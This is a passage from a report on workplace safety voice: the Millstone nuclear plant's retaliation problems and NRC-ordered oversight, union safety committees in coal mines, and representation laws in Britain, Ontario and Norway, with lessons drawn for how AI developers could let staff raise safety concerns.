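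Supporting a colleague who raised a concern could be as risky as raising it. The NRC's *Notice of Violation* (1999) found that Northeast had demoted a supervisor in November 1993 partly because he had backed an employee with concerns about spent fuel. The NRC issued this finding more than five years after the demotion.

### Three closed reactors and one order

The reactors shut down for refuelling and equipment faults, not because of retaliation. Unit 1 stopped for routine refuelling in November 1995, and the NRC then demanded assurances that it would operate within its licence. Northeast shut Units 2 and 3 early in 1996 after finding faults in safety equipment. In June the NRC put all three in a category of reactors that could restart only with the commissioners' permission (Callan, 1998, *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*).

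By then engineers were finding thousands of problems, and the NRC suspected that staff had been reluctant to report them. Northeast's own reviews since 1991 had found that managers tended to punish people who raised concerns. According to a 1996 internal document that Time obtained, 38% of employees did not trust management enough to speak up willingly. The NRC had fined the company three times since 1993 for retaliation.

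In its *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (24 October 1996), the NRC reasoned that both it and the company, Northeast, relied on staff to notice faults, so the plant was less safe when staff were afraid to report them. The order gave Northeast 60 days to submit a plan for handling concerns and preventing retaliation, and 30 days to propose an independent monitor. The monitor had to report to the NRC and the company at the same time, so managers could not soften its findings before the NRC saw them.

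### What the NRC expects and what the law protects

The NRC uses the term "safety-conscious work environment" for a workplace where employees feel free to raise concerns with managers or the regulator without fear of retaliation. To meet this definition, managers must also review concerns promptly, rank them by importance to safety, resolve them and tell employees the result. The NRC set out this expectation in a policy statement, which is not a binding regulation, but the October order made it a condition of restart at Millstone.

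An NRC regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids plant operators and their contractors from punishing anyone for raising a nuclear safety concern, including one raised only inside the company. The NRC can fine an operator but can't award an employee back pay. For that, the employee must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days of the retaliation, under Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. The department can order reinstatement and compensation, and the burden of proof is similar to the one in California's SB 53.

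Nuclear law covers contractors' employees as well as supervisors, whom Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act excludes. It also holds operators responsible for their contractors. At the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, the NRC proposed fining the operator $55,000 because a contractor's acting supervisor had retaliated against an electrician.

### The new reporting system

A task force of volunteers, including contractors and union representatives, drew up Northeast's plan. In January 1997 the task force recommended a new employee concerns programme and a panel of employees to oversee it.

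An employee concerns programme is an office at a nuclear plant that handles problems staff can't resolve with their managers or don't want to take to them. Unlike an ombudsperson, it investigates concerns and decides whether they are justified. At Millstone, an interviewer wrote down the concern, checked the wording with the employee and tried to settle it informally. If that failed, the office classified the case and assigned an investigator, who kept the employee informed. The office grew from three or four people before the order to about 25 by April 1998.

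The Employee Concerns Oversight Panel had about 16 volunteers, ranging from hourly workers to managers, and reported to the head of the nuclear business. It audited the concerns programme, reviewed alleged retaliation and surveyed about 300 people every quarter. The restart also required the panel's approval, which gave employees a formal say in a major decision. None of the AI staff protests had won such a say. But colleagues had not elected the panel's members, who also had an interest in getting their employer's reactors running again.

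Northeast chose Little Harbor Consultants as the outside monitor, and the NRC approved the choice after interviewing the firm's team and checking its finances. Little Harbor's contract barred it from other work for Northeast for a year after the order ended, so it could not expect a reward for a favorable report. It interviewed 239 workers in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998, and presented its findings at public meetings. It also made about 111 recommendations, and Northeast had to answer each one.

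Northeast also brought in managers from other utilities. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Marty Bowling of Virginia Power led the recovery of Unit 2 with the full authority of a Northeast officer. Staff rated their supervisors and managers on a scale from 1 to 8, and those who scored below 4 had to work on improving. This was a considerable change from early 1996, when the company responded to the crisis with a reorganisation in which it promoted DeBarba.

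### Two dismissals during the repair

In July 1997 two contract engineers raised concerns about a new manual for the plant's motor-operated valves. One asked to review a copy. Their supervisor said he would provide it the next day, but instead emailed the department that nobody had asked for a review. The engineer refused to come to the manager's office to discuss this, which the supervisor considered insubordination. The supervisor accused the other engineer of missing deadlines and raising his voice. Both engineers lost their jobs in August.

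The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1999) notes that the supervisor had recorded no complaints about either man until two days before he recommended dismissing them. The company's legal and contracts departments reviewed the dismissals without asking for evidence.

The concerns programme identified the retaliation, and so did Little Harbor in its own investigation. Northeast told the NRC in September, withdrew the dismissals and offered both men their jobs back. The NRC still proposed an $88,000 fine, partly because senior managers had reacted slowly and nobody had trained the contractors' supervisors in the law.

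Disciplinary action in the training department that July had also alarmed staff. In response to both incidents, Northeast created an Executive Review Board to review any discipline more severe than a verbal warning before it took effect. Its members were the heads of operations, human resources and contracts, and the manager responsible for the work environment, and the chairman of the employee panel also attended. The board considered whether the discipline might be retaliation and whether, even if it wasn't, it would frighten colleagues. By contrast, a court usually examines an employer's motive only after the person has lost the job, when most of the damage is done.

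### The tests for restart

Northeast set four criteria, which the NRC and Little Harbor used in their assessments:

- Employees are willing to raise concerns.
- Managers evaluate, prioritise and resolve them effectively.
- The concerns programme deals effectively with those that managers have not resolved.
- Managers find and fix parts of the plant where the work environment is poor.

Little Harbor graded the company on each criterion from red to green. In April 1998 Little Harbor and the employee panel both judged all four good enough for restart. Callan's figures show how reporting had changed:

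| | 1996 | 1997 | January–February 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised with the company | 96 | 199 | 47 |
| Allegations made to the NRC | 71 | 74 | 10 |
| Company concerns per NRC allegation | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.7 |

A rise in reports could mean more trust or more problems, as with the guardians in English hospitals. Two things suggest more trust at Millstone. Staff increasingly took problems to the company instead of the regulator, which they would be unlikely to do if they had become more afraid of the company. The company also found about 55% of the concerns justified in both 1996 and 1997, so the extra reports were apparently no weaker than the earlier ones. However, the company made that judgement itself, and the NRC still received 74 allegations about Millstone in 1997, the most for any US nuclear site.

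Other measures were less informative. Of the people Little Harbor contacted, 88% said they would use the concerns programme again, but that figure excludes anyone who had been too afraid to use it. The number of work groups on the company's list of problem areas fell from 33 to nine. But the company had stopped listing groups whose problems it caught early, and the NRC warned that the count might no longer be useful.

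### Whether the improvement lasted

The commissioners approved Unit 3's restart in June 1998. Seven months later, Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, reported no backsliding but "some fragility". He recommended ending the required third-party oversight, and the Commission agreed.

According to Travers, the employee panel had struggled because its role was too broad, so Northeast gave it a new charter and planned to move its surveys to another office. Northeast also wanted to keep using Little Harbor for periodic audits, and NRC staff did not object to dropping the one-year ban on further work. Dropping the ban kept an experienced critic involved, but it removed a safeguard against flattering reports just as the monitor became an ordinary contractor.

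Unit 2 restarted in May 1999, while Northeast decided to close Unit 1 permanently for economic reasons. In 2020, inspectors found eight violations at Millstone, none serious, and both remaining reactors stayed under normal oversight, according to The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021). This is good evidence that the plant operated safely, but only indirect evidence that staff still felt free to raise concerns. The plant also had a different owner by then.

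The changes at Millstone did not solve the problem across the nuclear industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) lists Davis-Besse in Ohio among the plants where ignoring or punishing workers had contributed to severe safety problems. In 2002, workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

### What made the company change

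The shutdown best explains why Northeast finally acted. Its managers had received much the same diagnosis since 1991, and three fines had not led them to act. Early in 1996 the company estimated that keeping Millstone shut until at least June would cost $75 million, about 850 times the later fine over the valve engineers. Retaliation could now add to that cost by delaying the restart.

But the shutdown also gave some managers a motive to retaliate. The NRC found evidence that the valve supervisor and his manager felt pressure to finish the manual on schedule and saw the two engineers as obstacles. The engineers lost their jobs even though executives had strong reasons to avoid a scandal. The concerns programme and Little Harbor uncovered the retaliation within weeks, whereas the supervisor demoted in 1993 had waited years for a finding.

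The employee panel probably mattered less at first than the new managers and the revised concerns programme. The average rating that staff gave their supervisors and managers rose from 4.71 in November 1996 to 5.70 in June 1997, and then only to 5.80 that November. About nine-tenths of the gain came before October 1997, when the panel first had enough full-time members to work properly. Most of it also came before Little Harbor began its interviews. However, the survey measured opinions of managers, not willingness to report concerns. Employees also had some influence before the panel did, because they had helped to design the new programme through the task force.

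Northeast introduced these measures together at one plant, so their effects can't be fully separated. The months after Unit 3's restart also don't show how the company would behave without the threat of a shutdown, because it still needed the NRC's permission to restart Unit 2.

An AI developer could set up a board to review discipline without waiting for a regulator, and could make an elected employee a voting member. The threat of a shutdown is harder to copy. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI is the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a model's release. If that power extends far enough, the committee could block a release until a credible retaliation complaint from one of the model's testers was resolved.

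## Unions and joint safety committees in mines and other workplaces

Coal mining is a better test than Millstone of whether organised workers reduce harm. Millstone was a single plant that changed many things at once, while the United States has had thousands of underground coal mines, some unionised and some not, whose operators must report injuries to a federal regulator. From 1993 to 2010, union mines had fewer deaths and serious injuries than similar non-union mines. Studies of other industries have found much weaker effects or none.

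### Union and non-union coal mines

The United Mine Workers of America, the main coal miners' union, has health and safety committees at individual mines. Committee members inspect the mine themselves, accompany government inspectors and train colleagues. In extreme cases they can shut a hazardous section of the mine, a power the union won in its collective agreement with a group of coal operators. No staff body at an AI company is known to have a comparable power over a model.

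Most studies of the 1970s and 1980s nevertheless found no benefit from unions, and several found more reported injuries at union mines. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, used better data on 2,635 underground mines from 1993 to 2010, of which 355 had a union for at least part of that time. She compared injuries per hour worked at union and nonunion mines, adjusting for each mine's size, age, productivity, location, mining method, and recent injuries and penalties. A second version of the analysis, for 1998 to 2010, added confidential details such as coal seam thickness.

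| Difference at union mines | Public data, 1993–2010 | Confidential data added, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-traumatic injuries | +35% | +26% |
| All reported injuries | +15% | +5% (not statistically significant) |
| Traumatic injuries | −24% | −31% |
| Deaths | −65% | −58% (weakly significant) |

Traumatic injuries here are those with a sudden cause and visible effects, such as fractures, burns and amputations, and they include deaths. All other injuries, such as those from repetitive movements, are non-traumatic. The estimated reduction in deaths is imprecise because deaths were rare, with 353 in the whole sample and 75 of those at union mines. The 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 83%.

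### Why a safer mine can report more injuries

Miners can choose whether to report a sore back. Those at non-union mines may not report it because they fear their employer, while a union may encourage miners to report injuries and help them claim compensation. Some union members may also exaggerate their injuries. Morantz cites earlier research in which union workers were more likely to receive compensation than non-union workers who described similar rates of injury.

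Suppose a non-union mine has 100 minor injuries and 20 serious ones in a year, and a union mine of the same size has 80 and 16, which is 20% fewer of each. If miners report every serious injury, but only 60% of minor ones at the non-union mine and 90% at the union mine, there are 80 reports at the non-union mine and 88 at the union mine, so the union mine appears 10% more dangerous even though it is safer.

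Serious injuries are therefore a better measure, and deaths are better still because an employer can hardly hide a death. Morantz found that union mines looked worst on non-traumatic injuries and progressively better on all injuries, traumatic injuries and deaths, as expected if reporting habits explain the odd totals. The extra reports of minor injuries are also indirect evidence that miners with a union feel freer to speak up, though some of those reports could be exaggerated.

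### How else union mines might differ

Miners may be more likely to form a union where the rock is dangerous, which would make unions look less effective than they are. Most researchers who have considered the problem expect a bias in this direction. But operators who spend little on safety might be the best at keeping unions out, which would make unions look more effective than they are. Morantz knew of no research confirming this possibility. She also could not measure pay, experience or age at each mine. National surveys suggest that union miners were older, with a median age of 51 in 2010 compared with 45.5 for other miners.

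Comparing the same mine before and after it gained or lost a union is one way to deal with such differences. In the 164 mines that changed status, deaths were still about 62% lower under a union. Traumatic injuries were only about 10% lower, which could easily be due to chance, and the difference disappeared when Morantz added the confidential data. She distrusts this comparison because at least half of these mines went through a major disruption around the same time, such as a new owner or a halving of production. Her caution is justified, but it means the main result on traumatic injuries depends on comparing different mines. That result is also hard to check because the government does not let Morantz share the data showing which mines had a union.

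The benefit was largest at the biggest mines, where traumatic injuries were about 30% lower. The smallest half of mines showed no clear reduction. The difference in traumatic injuries was small and uncertain before 1999, then exceeded 30%. Morantz's preferred explanation is that the union began training its safety committees seriously in the 1980s and needed years to build up experienced members. Government inspectors also scrutinised union mines more closely, but that difference was greatest at small mines, so it probably doesn't explain the pattern. If training is the explanation, a new committee at an AI company might achieve little in its first few years.

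### What the law lets safety representatives do

In Britain, the *Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977* set out the rights of safety representatives appointed by recognised unions. In Ontario, Canada, the Occupational Health and Safety Act requires a joint committee at most workplaces with 20 or more workers, whether or not they have a union.

| | Britain | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
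| Who represents staff | People the union appoints | At least half the committee, chosen by workers or their union |
| Inspection | Every three months, and after serious accidents or major changes | Normally every month |
| Information | Safety documents the employer must keep, and other information representatives need | Information about hazards and safety tests |
| Time and training | Paid time for both | Paid time; at least one member from each side must complete approved training |
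| Stopping work | No power under the regulations | Two trained members, one from each side, can order a stop together |

British employers must also consult representatives in good time about how new technology will affect the health and safety of the staff they represent. But an employer can withhold information if releasing it would seriously damage the business for reasons unrelated to health and safety. An AI company could try to use that exception for unpublished test results.

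Ontario's joint safety committees can make written recommendations, and the employer must respond in writing within 21 days. The employer can reject the recommendations, just as an airline can reject those of the committee that reviews its pilots' reports.

Norway's Working Environment Act gives a single representative more power. An elected safety representative who believes that employees' lives or health are in immediate danger can halt the work if nothing else will avert the danger. The halt lasts until the labour inspectorate decides whether work may continue, and the representative is not liable for the employer's losses.

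### The right to refuse dangerous work

An individual can sometimes refuse a task without waiting for a representative. In Ontario, a worker who has reason to believe that a machine is likely to endanger them or another worker can refuse to use it. The supervisor must investigate with the worker and a worker representative present. If the worker still has reasonable grounds to refuse, a government inspector decides. Meanwhile, the employer may ask someone else to do the job, but must first tell that person about the refusal and the reasons for it. Punishing the worker for a proper refusal is illegal.

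American law is narrower. A federal rule protects workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no safer option, such as calling an inspector in time. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1980, in a case about two workers at a Whirlpool factory who refused to step onto a wire screen high above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier.

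These rights mostly concern danger to workers, so a researcher who refused to release a model that might harm the public could rarely use them. Britain is a partial exception because its employment law protects staff who take appropriate steps to protect themselves "or other persons" from serious and imminent danger. In 1999 an appeal tribunal held that "other persons" could include the public, in the case of a chef who refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat. An engineer in London might rely on that ruling if a model were about to cause serious harm, but probably not if the danger were years away or hard to specify. The ruling would be even less help to the DeepMind staff who want a right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

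### British committees and injury rates

The best-known British study appeared to show that joint committees halve injuries. In *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995) analysed 432 private manufacturers from a 1990 workplace survey. They estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees where management handled safety alone. The rate was 5.7 lower where unions chose all the employee members of a safety committee, and 4.9 lower where unions chose none. The small difference between these reductions suggests that having a committee mattered more than whether unions chose its members.

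British safety authorities repeated the claim that union committees halve injuries, and *The Union Effect*, a paper from the TUC, Britain's national federation of unions, cites the study behind it. Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, could not reproduce the finding from the same survey. They estimated 5.1 injuries per 1,000 under management alone and between 4.1 and 4.8 under most kinds of joint arrangement. The only kind with a statistically significant benefit covered just 12 workplaces.

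The original analysis divided its 432 workplaces by more than 40 variables, including eight kinds of safety arrangement, 19 industries and 11 regions. Some categories contained only a few factories, so small changes in the sample could change the result. When Nichols and colleagues combined all the joint arrangements, the rate was 2.9 injuries per 1,000, compared with 3.4 under management alone. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The same simple comparison in a 1998 survey also found no significant difference.

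Another difficulty was that only workplaces with a recognised union had a legal right to demand a committee in 1990, and staff may have organised because their workplace was dangerous. A test that tried to correct for this with the 1998 data found a large benefit, 26 injuries per 1,000 against 36. Because the result depended so heavily on the method, Nichols and colleagues concluded only that safety should not be left to management alone. In *Trade Unions, institutional mediation and industrial safety*, Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2007) later described research on unions and injury rates as often indeterminate.

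### Why representation helps people use their rights

A legal right to call an inspector does little good if workers are afraid to use it. Weil (2004), in *Individual Rights and Collective Agents*, explains why individuals use such rights too rarely. The person who complains bears the whole burden, including the risk of retaliation and the effort of learning the rules, while everyone exposed to the hazard benefits.

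Suppose repairing a ventilation system would be worth $200 to each of 50 workers, but complaining would cost the person who did it $3,000. Nobody complains, although the repair is worth $10,000 to the group. A union can act on the combined benefit. It can also reduce the cost of complaining, because it already knows the procedure and can defend the person who complained. Weil acknowledges that a union may also use complaints to pressure an employer during pay talks.

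Committees required by law could do some of what unions do at workplaces without one. Oregon began requiring them in 1991. Under the 2015 text of the Oregon Revised Statutes, *Rules for ORS 654.176; contents*, employees and the employer have equal numbers of members, and the employees' members are volunteers or elected by colleagues. Weil compared government inspection records from the two years before the requirement and the two years after. Enforcement increased considerably at union workplaces but only slightly at most non-union ones, which widened the gap between them. The increase was more noticeable at large non-union workplaces.

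This suggests a committee needs some independent support before staff will use it, although a large employer may provide enough stability and expertise without a union. However, Weil measured enforcement, and more inspections or penalties do not necessarily mean fewer injuries.

Close union elections give stronger evidence of cause and effect. A workplace where a union wins with 51% of the vote should be much like one where it loses with 49%, so later differences probably come from the union. *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement* (Sojourner and Yang, 2020) applied this method to American elections held between 1985 and 2009. A narrow win led to about seven more inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces, compared with an average of 30. The increase came from inspections prompted by complaints, not those the regulator scheduled itself, as Weil's explanation predicts.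 When inspectors came, a union representative was about 27 percentage points more likely to accompany them.

The method has a weakness here. The number of elections changes abruptly at the 50% line, so employers or unions may have influenced some close results. Sojourner and Yang reduced the problem by adjusting for each workplace's earlier record. They found no significant effect on injuries, but their data left out most workplace deaths, so they could easily have missed an effect.

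*Labor Unions and Workplace Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2022) also used close elections and had better injury data. Unionisation had no detectable effect on the average accident rate. It did seem to lower rates at workplaces that already had fewer than two cases per 100 full-time workers a year, especially in manufacturing and where the union represented many people. Results for the more dangerous workplaces were inconclusive. As in the mines, more complete reporting could have hidden a real improvement, but the study does not establish this.

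The evidence that unions help workers use their safety rights is stronger than the evidence that they prevent injuries. The best evidence for prevention comes from the coal mines, where committees were experienced, inspections were frequent and some agreements gave committees the power to close part of the mine.

### When the danger is to the public

Miners on a safety committee are trying to avoid their own deaths, but the people most at risk from an AI company's model are usually outside the company. This removes half of Weil's mechanism. If a flaw threatens only outsiders, the total benefit to employees of fixing it is near zero, whether there are 50 of them or 5,000. It may be negative if a delay would lower the value of their shares. Many employees care about the public, but a representative body can't assume that its members share an interest in caution. It could still make speaking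 up easier for those who want to.

Workers' safety and public safety can also conflict. A factory that treats its toxic waste on site may protect its neighbours while exposing its own staff to dangerous work. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Schauf and Schoonjans, 2022) studied close union elections at American plants between 1991 and 2020 and found that unionisation reduced the combined amount of waste that plants recycled, treated or burned for energy on site. That probably spared some workers a hazard. The neighbours would have benefited if the plants produced less waste, but not if they released more of it.

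The worst harms from AI may also be too rare to show whether safety committees work. Suppose five developers have good committees and five have none, and each company without a committee has one serious incident every ten years on average. If committees halve the risk, the companies without them would average five incidents in total over a decade, and the others two or three. But if incidents happen independently, there is nearly a one in four chance that the companies with committees would have at least as many as those without. Morantz had 18 years of data from thousands of mines, and her estimate for deaths was still very uncertain.

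Counting smaller incidents would give more data but raise the same reporting problem as minor injuries in the mines. AI has no routine equivalent of a mining death, which is both serious and hard to hide. A developer could instead plant a known fault in some of its safety tests and record how often staff reported it, how quickly the report reached someone who could stop a release, and whether that person acted. This would test whether the committee and its reporting channel worked, though only for the kinds of fault the company thought to plant.
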